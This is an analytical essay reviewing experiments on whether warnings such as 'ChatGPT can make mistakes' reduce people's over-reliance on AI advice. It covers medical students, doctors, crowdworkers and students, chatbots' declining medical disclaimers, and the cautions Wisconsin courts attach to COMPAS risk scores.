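A warning that keeps people from picking up an AI's mistakes might also keep them from learning what it gets right. These experiments could hardly detect that drawback because the participants needed so little teaching.

### Why an easy task flatters a warning

In the last experiment, people without an AI got about 97% of the 60 samples right, while the AI got 83%. The best policy was therefore to ignore the AI's labels, and any message that made people follow them less would tend to improve their results.

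Suppose someone copies every label and is right 83% of the time. A warning then leads them to judge one sample in five for themselves, chosen at random. On this task they would be right on about 86% of the samples:

0.8 × 0.833 + 0.2 × 0.968 = 0.86

The warning looks helpful only because the task is easy. If the task were harder and they could get only 60% right alone, the same change in behaviour would lower their accuracy to about 79%, by the follow-or-ignore arithmetic.

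Vicente and Matute report that telling students the AI's error rate did not affect their performance on samples the AI labelled correctly. The ease of the task also explains this result, because a student who distrusted a correct label only had to look at the cells to reach the same answer. Most of the students' error rates on these samples were zero or 1%, so there was very little under-reliance for a test to find. Extra checking might have taken students longer, but Vicente and Matute did not compare how long the groups took.

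Such harm should be easiest to see on the hardest samples. In the last experiment, people without the AI misclassified 13% of the samples with 40% dark cells. When the AI labeled these samples correctly, the error rate was 3% among unwarned people and 5% among warned ones. The warning may have slightly reduced the AI's benefit, but a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Vicente and Matute defend the easy task by arguing that organisations often use AI where it is no better than people, perhaps to process more cases, reduce fatigue or employ fewer staff. This is a good reason to study the errors, but it weakens the case for the warning as a remedy. If a clinic introduces an AI so that staff can process twice as many samples, a warning that makes them examine each one carefully uses up some of the time the clinic hoped to save. Participants in these experiments had no queue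 of patients and could look for as long as they liked.

The warning had other advantages in this experiment that it would lack in a hospital. Like the lesson in Skitka's simulator, it came shortly before people needed it, and they had a reliable way to check the aid. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI has to consider that the AI may have detected something real. In another experiment that Vicente and Matute describe, Vered and colleagues (2023) told participants that an AI's advice was not always correct and that they could contradict it, but the participants still followed its incorrect recommendations.

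A warning can also damage trust in a good system. Gaba and colleagues (2024), cited by Vicente and Matute, found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias. Vicente and Matute therefore recommend that warnings match a model's actual accuracy. Their own general warning did not include the AI's accuracy, so a company could use the same words for an AI that is wrong once in six cases or once in 6,000.

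## "ChatGPT can make mistakes" shown to medical students

Participants in the tissue experiments saw the general warning once, before the task. ChatGPT users see one whenever they open the program, because OpenAI prints "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." below the text box. This notice combines a general warning with an instruction to check. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested it on medical students.

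### Three cases that fitted two diagnoses

Kıyak and colleagues had 186 fourth-year medical students read three short patient descriptions and choose between two diagnoses for each. They wrote every case to include signs of both diagnoses, so neither answer was clearly wrong. After each choice, feedback under ChatGPT's name always explained why the other diagnosis was correct, and the student could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly assigned some students to see a prominent notice with the feedback saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

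Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases, compared with 15.3% for students who didn't see it. If the groups were equal in size, each made 279 decisions, so the difference is about two changed answers. Kıyak and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.09 for changing an answer with the notice versus without it (95% interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 means no effect.

That interval is wide. Applied directly to the 15.3%, its limits would mean that the notice either cut changes to about 8% or raised them to about 32%. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because the ratio comes from a model of how an individual student's odds shift, and the average over all students shifts less. The raw percentages give a margin of six to ten points either way, depending on how similar each student's three answers were. Even so, the trial could have missed an effect that cut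 changes by nearly half or raised them by half.

In Vicente and Matute's two warning experiments, the warning removed an estimated little over a quarter of the errors people made while the AI was on. The same proportional cut among the medical students would be about four points, and a trial would need roughly a thousand students to detect it reliably. The medical student trial found no effect, but it was too small to detect a modest one, so the "fail" in the paper's title is too strong.

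### Was trust already at its floor?

Kıyak and colleagues think the notice did nothing because the students already trusted ChatGPT so little. They measured this by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first answer towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The students averaged 0.15, half the 0.30 in a meta-analysis of earlier experiments on advice. In their view, ChatGPT's credibility was already near a "behavioural floor", so one more caution could not lower it much.

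This is plausible, and it would explain why a warning did more in the tissue task, where unwarned people followed about a third of the wrong labels. But students still changed about 15% of their answers, so the notice could have reduced that rate.

The comparison with 0.30 is also weaker than it looks, because experiments on advice usually ask for numbers. Someone who guesses that two cities are 500 km apart, hears an adviser say 700 and settles on 560 has given the advice a weight of 0.30. A student choosing between two diagnoses can't move part of the way, so every decision scores 0 or 1 and the average is the share of answers that students changed. (The standard deviation that Kıyak and colleagues report, 0.36, is what a mixture of 15% ones and 85% zeros would produce.) A student whose confidence fell from 80% to 60% after the feedback would have kept the same diagnosis and scored 0. The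 same amount of persuasion can therefore produce a lower weight in this task than in the earlier ones.

Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students "underweight" the AI's advice, but these cases provide no standard for judging that. When people estimate numbers, giving little weight to a good adviser is usually a mistake, because averaging two people's estimates partly cancels out their errors. Diagnoses can't be averaged, and if a case fits two diagnoses equally well, a student who changes every answer will be right as often as one who changes none.

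The trial also did not measure commission errors, because nothing in the cases decisively contradicted the feedback. The students were choosing whether to swap one defensible answer for another. A notice could make people much better at rejecting plainly wrong advice without affecting that choice. Testing this requires answers that the experimenters know to be right or wrong, which other researchers have used to test reminders inside a chatbot's replies.

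The design also gave the notice little chance to help. Students could hardly follow the instruction to "check important info", since rereading the case would again have turned up evidence for both diagnoses. Many had presumably read the same sentence in ChatGPT itself, so the trial compared students who had just been reminded with students who had probably been warned before. The feedback also disagreed with every student on all three cases. Real advice would rarely do that, and it may have made some students suspicious with or without a notice.

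The notice may have made a few students think harder about disagreeing with the AI. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% of those who did not. But chance alone would produce a gap that large about six times in a hundred, and the notice did not change how often students gave way to the AI.

### Doctors after a 20-hour course

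Advice from ChatGPT mattered a good deal more in a trial with qualified doctors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. This is far more than any notice could convey.

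Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, alongside their usual reference sources. Qazi and colleagues gave 22 of the doctors error-free recommendations and gave the other 22 recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each, and the next steps they proposed.

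| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 points for the reasoning score (interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis (10.0 to 26.6). These intervals are narrow for 44 people, about as wide as one would expect if the 264 answers were independent. Since one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other, the real uncertainty is probably greater. Chance would still be an unlikely explanation for a drop this size unless each doctor's answers were very similar.

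The averages also understate the errors' effect, because half of the second group's cases had no planted error. If that group did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, it got only about 62% of first-choice diagnoses right on the three with them. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors reached only some of the doctors and must have affected those who read them more than the averages suggest.

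It is harder to say how far the errors made the doctors worse, because the trial had no group working without ChatGPT. In the trial's registry entry, in Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a larger gap in scores counts as a sign of stronger automation bias. But good advice may raise one group's scores while bad advice lowers the other's. If doctors working alone would have got 75% of such cases right, the errors misled a fair number of them. If they would have got 62% right, the second group only missed the help that the first group received.

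The trial also doesn't show how much the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 30 points, which would mean the training prevented about half the loss, or they might have lost the same 14. The course might even have made doctors more willing to consult ChatGPT. Testing the training would require giving the same cases and planted errors to doctors who had not taken it. The trial does show that doctors could still be misled by a language model after a thorough introduction to the weaknesses of such models, just as Skitka's crews could still be misled by wrong directives after a lesson on automation bias.

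The medical students accepted wrong advice less than the doctors seem to have done, and one reason may be that the students had to answer before the feedback appeared. The doctors could read a recommendation before forming a view, so they may have adopted it without needing a reason to abandon an answer of their own. Neither trial varied the order, so this is a guess. Answering first would also make a good aid less useful if people then cling to wrong guesses, as the readers of game-show transcripts did.

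### How often chatbots attach a medical disclaimer

The notice beneath the chat box is the same for every question, but a chatbot's answer can also include its own warning, such as a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor. These warnings have become much rarer. In early 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 common health questions to 17 language models, three times each, for *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the model released in 2022, and in an average of 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

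The decline is real, but its size depends heavily on a few models and topics. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which attached disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of its answers about medicines and their interactions. Without the mental health questions, its rate would have been about 13%. Most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose rate was 57.2%. The other eight models released that year averaged just over 1%, so most chatbots had nearly stopped attaching disclaimers before 2025.

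Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. The 1.05% figure doesn't match their results for each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 27% of its answers about mammograms, 69% about chest X-rays and 26% about skin photographs. The three other 2025 models included almost none, so the average across all four is about 10%. Disclaimers on images have therefore become less common, but probably only by about half.

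It is unclear why companies dropped the disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that companies competing for users may be trying to win their trust. Sharma and colleagues note that outsiders can't see which design changes caused the decline in disclaimers.

Newer counts differ widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 mental health cases. Overall, 11% of the answers contained an explicit disclaimer, but the rate ranged from under 2% for 21 of the models to 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In 85% of the answers, the model advised seeing a professional. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across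 Urgency Levels*, put 227 real patients' queries to four models and found such advice in 97% of the answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, questioned ten chatbots about low back pain and counted any statement like "for reference only; please consult a professional doctor".

| Test | What counted | Share of answers |
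|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, health questions, 2022 model | "Not a doctor" or similar | 26.3% |
| Sharma and colleagues, health questions, 2025 models | "Not a doctor" or similar | 0.97% |
| Flathers and colleagues, mental health | "Not a doctor" or similar | 11% |
| Flathers and colleagues, mental health | Advice to see a professional | 85% |
| Reis and colleagues, patients' queries | Advice to see a professional | 97% |
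| Zhang and colleagues, back pain, text | Either, in one statement | 82.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, back pain, with scans | Either, in one statement | 28% |

Disclaimer rates depend on what counts as a disclaimer and on the questions asked. Grok 3 attached no disclaimers to its answers in Sharma and colleagues' test, but at least 99% of its answers to Reis and colleagues included a disclaimer or a referral. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 80.7% on mental health, but only 12% when Flathers and colleagues wrote as patients. The 11% for 2026 is therefore not evidence that disclaimers are coming back.

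A referral such as "see a doctor about this" is arguably more useful than the disclaimer "I am not a doctor" because it gives users a way to check the answer, as the gauge did for the pump operator. In an experiment by Timothy Bickmore and others, cited by Reis and colleagues, people who heard a disclaimer from a conversational assistant were more likely to contact a health professional. Contacting a professional is different from rejecting a wrong answer, but it may matter more for a worried patient.

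Referrals can also show people which answers to worry about. All four models that Reis and colleagues tested gave more urgent referrals for more urgent cases. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but also want disclaimers to vary with the seriousness of the case. The second proposal is better, because attaching the word "Verify" to every directive didn't help Skitka's crews. But varying the message helps only if warnings appear where errors are likely, and in Zhang and colleagues' test they often didn't. The chatbots averaged 1.7 out of 4 for their diagnoses when interpreting scans, yet only 14 of their 50 answers to questions with images included a disclaimer. That rate is imprecise because each chatbot answered only five such questions, but it is far below the 82.8% for text.

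Doctors receive the fewest warnings of either kind. Flathers and colleagues wrote each case three ways, as a clinician, a relative or a patient might put it. Models advised seeing a professional in 66% of their answers to clinicians and 95% of their answers to the others. They attached an explicit disclaimer to 6% of answers to clinicians and 14% of answers to the others. Much of that difference makes sense, because psychiatrists have little use for advice to see a psychiatrist. But a doctor who consults a chatbot in clinical shorthand will often get an answer with no caution beyond whatever the company prints under the chat box.

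## A reminder to verify, added to a chatbot's answers

A company can put a reminder to verify inside the chatbot's answer instead of under the chat box, where regular users may no longer look. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this kind of reminder. They decided in advance whether each piece of advice would be right or wrong, so they could measure whether the reminder helps people tell good answers from bad ones. The trial on medical students could not measure this because its cases fitted two diagnoses.

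### Four questions and one extra sentence

The 400 participants were American crowdworkers. Each answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated how many beans were in two photographed jars, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. For the logic questions, the advice argued for the right option or for a wrong one. For the jars, it gave a number that was about right, too high or too low. Participants earned $1.28 plus a bonus of up to 26 cents for good answers.

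A quarter of the participants read plain advice. Another quarter read the same advice followed by a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and gave the reason that the chatbot might not know the user's full context. Like the notice in ChatGPT, this sentence combines a general warning with an instruction to check.

The other two groups saw more elaborate redesigns. One highlighted in red the words the model was least certain about. The other left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the argument.

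### Two rates and their ratio

Bo and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer, because nobody has a decision to make when the two agree. They called advice helpful if following it would have improved the answer and harmful if it would not. They then calculated two rates:

- the share of helpful advice that people followed, which falls when they under-rely on the AI
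- the share of harmful advice that people resisted, which falls when they over-rely on it

To combine the two, they divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which people followed harmful advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed the AI equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they could not tell the difference. A higher ratio means they could, to some extent.

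On the logic questions, people who read plain advice followed 66% of the helpful advice and resisted 44% of the harmful advice. With the reminder, people followed 71% of the helpful advice and resisted 56% of the harmful advice.

Plain advice: 0.66 ÷ (1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.2

With the reminder: 0.71 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 1.6

| Advice on the logic questions | Helpful advice followed | Harmful advice resisted | Ratio | p-value of the ratio, against plain advice |
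|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 | |
| With the reminder | 71% | 56% | 1.62 | .04 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 | .2 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 1.54 | .09 |

The two elaborate redesigns also made people resist harmful advice more often, but those people seem to have followed helpful advice less often. Both rates improved only with the reminder.

The ratio can be misleading on its own. Someone who follows 20% of helpful advice and 10% of harmful advice has a ratio of 2, while someone who follows 90% and 50% has a ratio of 1.8. Given 100 pieces of each kind, the first person makes 110 right decisions out of 200 and the second makes 140. A message that made people ignore nearly everything the AI wrote could therefore produce a high ratio, so the two rates matter more.

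### Is the improvement real?

The evidence is weak. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. They compared the ratio for plain advice with the ratio for each of the three redesigns, once for the logic questions and in three ways for the jars. Of these 12 comparisons, only the one for the reminder on the logic questions had a p-value below .05. Correcting for just the three comparisons on the logic questions would raise that p-value from .04 to .12.

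The tests also appear to be one-sided, so they count only chance differences in the direction observed. For two equal rates of 0.8, the paper reports a p-value of .5, while the usual two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided p-value for the reminder's ratio would be about .08, even before any correction.

The reminder may have helped people resist harmful advice, since the gain was 12 points with a margin of error of about 12. There is hardly any evidence that it helped them follow helpful advice, where the gain was five points with a margin of about 18, based on about 50 decisions in each group. Bo and colleagues write that the reminder reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, but only the claim about over-reliance has any real support.

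The reminder did not reliably change how many of people's final answers were right. Across all four groups, people answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly before seeing the AI's advice and 46.1% after. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

A better ratio can leave accuracy almost unchanged because harmful advice includes wrong advice to someone whose first answer was also wrong, and switching from one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy. The published totals imply that between two fifths and three fifths of the harmful cases were like this. If the reminder's effects on the two rates were real, they would have raised final accuracy by only about four to six points, which an experiment with 200 answers per group cannot reliably detect.

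It is also unclear how the reminder might have worked, because people could do little to verify the advice. Bo and colleagues had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only reread the question and think again. They did not spend much longer on the advice than people without the reminder. The reminder may just have made them a little less willing to switch answers.

Among people who switched to the AI's answer, those with the reminder also gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right (p = .04, again uncorrected), which suggests some ability to tell the two apart. No other group showed this difference on the logic questions. Across all groups, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

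### The jars

People can move part of the way towards a suggested number, so Bo and colleagues had to decide how far counted as following it. They tried three cut-offs on the weight of advice.

| What counts as following | Helpful advice followed, plain / reminder | Harmful advice resisted, plain / reminder | Ratio, plain / reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any move towards the advice | 91% / 91% | 15% / 22% | 1.07 / 1.17 |
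| Moving more than halfway | 80% / 74% | 39% / 47% | 1.32 / 1.38 |
| Moving almost all the way | 47% / 39% | 68% / 79% | 1.45 / 1.91 |

The ratio was higher with the reminder at every cut-off, but none of the differences was statistically significant (p from .2 to .4). In the last two rows, people with the reminder resisted harmful advice more often, but they also followed helpful advice less often. The overall weight of advice was lower with the reminder (p = .03). On this task, the reminder seems to have made people follow the AI less, whether its number was good or bad.

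The estimates did not improve. Across all groups, they were off by an average of 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it, with no reliable differences between groups.

A reminder to verify may work only when people can verify, which would explain the difference between the two tasks. A logic question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, although doing so is hard. A photograph of a jar hides most of the beans, so someone who doubts the AI's number can only make their own guess. This explanation is speculative, since the tasks differed in other ways. Bo and colleagues point out that the advice about the jars was longer, which may have led some people to adopt it as a shortcut and others to disregard it.

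### Students with an unreliable tutor

Some of the same researchers had already tried a similar reminder on students doing real coursework. Bo, Kumar and colleagues report in *Disclosures & Disclaimers* on a spring 2024 trial with 199 computer science students in a university database course. The students did an assignment for bonus marks with help from a tutoring chatbot based on GPT-4. They answered the first question on their own and could then revise their answer after talking to the chatbot.

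The researchers instructed the tutor to end each reply to half of the students with a caution about its limitations, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy." The tutor wrote these cautions itself, so their wording varied.

The tutor did badly on the first question, which the researchers had not planned. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers, while their confidence in those answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

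| | With cautions | Without cautions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in mark (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | .06 |
| Changes made to the first answer | 1.04 | 1.26 | .19 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | .03 |

Students who saw the cautions lost fewer marks, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also made fewer changes to their answers, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference was that they wrote longer messages, perhaps because they explained their questions more fully, but this doesn't show that they checked the chatbot's answers.

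Bo and colleagues write that the cautions "improved learners' performance on the task", which is too strong for a p-value of .06. The paper on the later online experiment goes further, citing the classroom trial as having found that a disclaimer reduces over-reliance on wrong guidance. The trial's results are consistent with that claim but don't establish it.

As in the tissue experiments, the aid did more harm than good, so the trial could not show how much the same warnings would hurt students whose tutor was usually right.

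The students' comments suggest why a reminder to verify might have a limited effect. Many wanted the tutor to be reliable in the first place, or at least to cite the textbook or lecture material so they could check its claims. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be "on [the tutor] and not on me." Several trusted the tutor because their instructor had approved it, and a reminder at the end of a reply may not outweigh that approval.

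### Studies of trust and intentions

Other researchers have asked people what they think of a chatbot with a disclaimer, but have not observed how those people respond to wrong answers. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, surveyed 508 German adults in October 2023. Participants imagined that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, and they read a conversation on the subject between a user and a chatbot. Half also read a disclaimer about the chatbot's unknown data sources and possible quality problems.

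The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. People who saw it rated the chatbot as slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum Greussing and colleagues had set beforehand as meaningful. People's existing attitudes towards chatbots made far more difference.

Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer. When Greussing and colleagues asked whether they had read anything about the chatbot's data sources, 55% answered wrongly. But excluding them did not change the results, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. Greussing and colleagues suggest the disclaimer may have been too generic.

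It isn't clear that the disclaimer should have changed these ratings. Everything the chatbot wrote about sunscreen was correct, so readers who trusted it less would have been mistaken. An ideal disclaimer would lower trust only in false information, so a study with only correct information can't show whether a disclaimer is ideal or useless.

Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot's answers about travel and poor sleep. Half saw the answers alone. The others also saw labels below the answer, such as "authoritative source A", and a short panel warning that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for their circumstances. The panel recommended checking authoritative sources and consulting professionals.

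| | With notice and labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.41 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1 to 7) | 4.97 | 5.03 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 5.39 |
| Opened an optional panel of source information | 42% | 27% |

People who saw the notice and labels had a somewhat but reliably stronger intention to verify the answer. Their intention to rely on it was about the same. Someone can plan to check an answer and still expect to follow it, so these results leave open whether the notice would change any decision.

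Yu and colleagues recorded only one behaviour, whether people opened the source panel. The 15-point difference was significant before adjustment, but 30% of the people who saw the notice had been to college, compared with 14% of the others. After adjustment for education and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant (p = .07). Opening the panel took one tap and revealed only a brief neutral text, so Yu and colleagues treat it as a sign of curiosity rather than real checking.

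The labels are a worrying part of the design because "authoritative source A" does not refer to any source. People who saw the labels and the notice together trusted the answers slightly less, but the labels alone might have increased trust. Yu and colleagues tested only the combination, so they cannot separate the two effects. The chatbot's answers also contained no errors, so the study, like the one on sunscreen, provides no evidence about commission errors.

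### Saying where the AI fails

In a June 2026 review of research on chatbots' false answers, Blanchard and colleagues concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They considered information about where an AI tends to fail more promising, though they described the evidence as limited.

The verdict on general warnings is reasonable but rests on little evidence. Only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general notice: the trial on medical students, the online experiment by Bo and colleagues, and an experiment by Spearing and colleagues on misinformation written by AI. In Spearing's experiment, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI generally but did not reduce the influence of the false claims they then read. The table omits the warnings in Vicente and Matute's tissue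 task, which would have made the overall results for general warnings slightly better.

Blanchard and colleagues also describe the online experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, but the result does not fit that description. Bo and colleagues did not measure awareness of the AI's errors, and the reminder was the only intervention that seemed to improve people's use of advice on the logic questions, though that result is shaky for the statistical reasons above.

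The review's main evidence that more specific information might help is *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). In that study, 225 people each did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items. Some worked alone, others saw an AI's answers and read that it was 90% accurate, and the rest also saw notes on the kinds of item that the AI often got wrong, for example that it was 20% accurate for this type of item or that it confused two types of image 80% of the time.

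The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only three of the ten with notes, so its real accuracy was 73%. The 90% figure was false, but everyone who used the AI read it, so comparing people with and without the notes is still fair.

| Task | People with AI and notes, compared with people working alone | Did the notes help people correct the AI's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | About 14 points more accurate | No |
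| Satellite images | No reliable difference | No |
| Birds | About 8 points more accurate | On woodpeckers, but not on wrens |

The best evidence for such notes comes from the woodpecker task. People working alone could usually tell the two species apart. Those who saw only the AI's answers did worse because they made commission errors, accepting wrong labels that contradicted the picture. Adding the notes prevented such errors, so people did better than with the AI alone.

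But they did so for only one of the six kinds of difficult item. People with the AI and the notes beat people working alone on two of the three tasks, but they were not reliably more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without notes. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Blanchard and colleagues overstate these results when they write that the notes improved error checking "across three domains".

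The fake reviews show that a note can be hard to use even when its meaning is simple. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right about one type of review only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. On the ten items with notes, following the AI gave three right answers, and reversing it every time would have given seven. Someone who reversed the AI on these ten items and followed it on the other 20 would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%, but the participants scored below 73%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI when told it was probably wrong. A better note might have read, "For short reviews like this one, the opposite of the AI's answer is usually right."

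For a warning to work, people also have to mind the failure it describes. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, a 2026 paper, tested warnings on people whose political opinions an AI had put into words. Some of the warnings were specific, such as that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. People edited the AI's paragraphs 23.1% of the time without a warning, and none of the warnings reliably changed that rate. These writers were not accepting wrong answers to a question, and they may have thought that clearer prose was worth some distortion. Still, even warnings about a specific fault that the writers were likely to dislike did not reliably lead them to edit more.

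Having something to check an answer against can also help users. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when the answers cited sources or visibly contradicted themselves. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

### A notice that never changes

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence, as when people stop hearing a clock tick. Users may well stop noticing a permanent notice on a chatbot because, like the word "Verify" on the screens of Skitka's crews, it looks the same beside right and wrong answers. If most answers are right, a user who ignores it usually loses nothing.

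The experiments on reminders were too short to show whether their effect lasts. Participants in the online experiment read the reminder four times in about ten minutes, and the wording was probably new to them. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may not last, and suggest varying the wording or showing the reminder only where errors are especially common. The classroom paper makes a similar point about its cautions.

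No published experiment appears to have tested whether a permanent chatbot notice loses its effect over time. Researchers could test this directly by giving people a chatbot for several weeks, showing the notice to a random half of them, and inserting known errors into some answers throughout. If people with the notice accepted fewer errors than the others in the first week but just as many in the last, the notice would have lost its effect. Researchers would need many users and would have to mislead them about real questions, which may be why nobody has done it.

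*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) offers weak evidence of "banner blindness", the habit of overlooking messages at the top of a page. In the study, 52 participants read short texts with and without disclaimers and rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. For texts about AI, the average rating for a disclaimer at the top was 3.11 out of 5, which Todkar compares with 3.12 for texts without a disclaimer. But people who report moderate influence from a disclaimer they never saw are not giving usable answers, and a single session can't show how people respond to a disclaimer they see repeatedly.

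There is better evidence that people find repeated notices tiresome. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that survey respondents, most of whom already knew that AI can err, rated phrases like "AI can make mistakes" poorly. They preferred concrete advice such as "double-check for accuracy", and the paper concludes that regular users do not need a reminder with every prompt. This finding is about preferences, though, and the notices people prefer may not be the ones that work.

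The closest thing to a long-term test is a two-week study of a more active warning. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) had 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude install a browser extension that sent each reply to a second AI for review. In the first week, the extension recorded the problems the second AI found but did not show them to users. In the second week, it displayed a coloured label under each reply, which users could click to read what the problem was.

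Almost everyone (44 of 45) agreed that the labels had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. Elangovan and colleagues counted how often people responded to a flagged reply by asking for sources, checking a fact or challenging the chatbot. People did so after 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week, when they could not see the labels, and after 10.8% in the second, when they could. The difference was not significant (p = .32). Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, while requests for sources fell from 5.0% to 3.1%.

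The figures cover only what people typed to the chatbot, so they miss any checks people made elsewhere. The study also had no group without labels in the second week. Because it compared two whole weeks, it could not measure habituation to the labels, such as whether people paid less attention to them on the last day than on the first.

The labels were probably too common to be a useful signal, since the reviewer flagged about 44% of replies. Users also told Elangovan and colleagues that they felt more comfortable trusting replies without a flag, a side effect that a permanent notice lacks. They reported less checking of every kind while the labels were on, although only the fall in seeking other viewpoints was reliable. The reviewer had become a second aid for these users, with its own omission errors. It agreed with the researchers in only 75 of 100 test conversations about whether there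 was a problem.

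## Warnings required by law: Wisconsin courts and the EU AI Act

Companies choose whether to print "can make mistakes" under a chatbot, but the law requires some warnings. In Wisconsin, a judge who receives a computer-generated estimate of an offender's risk of reoffending must also receive a written list of the estimate's limits. The EU's AI Act will require companies that supply certain AI systems to help the people overseeing those systems stay aware of automation bias.

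### What a Wisconsin judge must be told

In 2013, Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, a corrections officer prepared a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a person's criminal record and an interview to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, keeps the method secret. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment *State v. Loomis* (2017), the judge relied partly on the scores in sentencing Loomis to six years in prison and five of supervision.

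Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the accuracy of a secret method, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that the program took his gender into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but set conditions on using the scores. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) notes that the ruling binds every trial court and intermediate appeal court in the state.

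Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge who considers the scores must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must list the limits on their use, together with five cautions:

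- Northpointe treats the program as a trade secret, so the court can't see how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on data about groups, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
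- Northpointe developed the program to help the Department of Corrections with treatment, supervision and parole, and did not design it for sentencing.

The court wanted officials to update the list of cautions as evidence came in, for example by removing the fourth caution's statement that no validation study had been completed for Wisconsin once one was completed.

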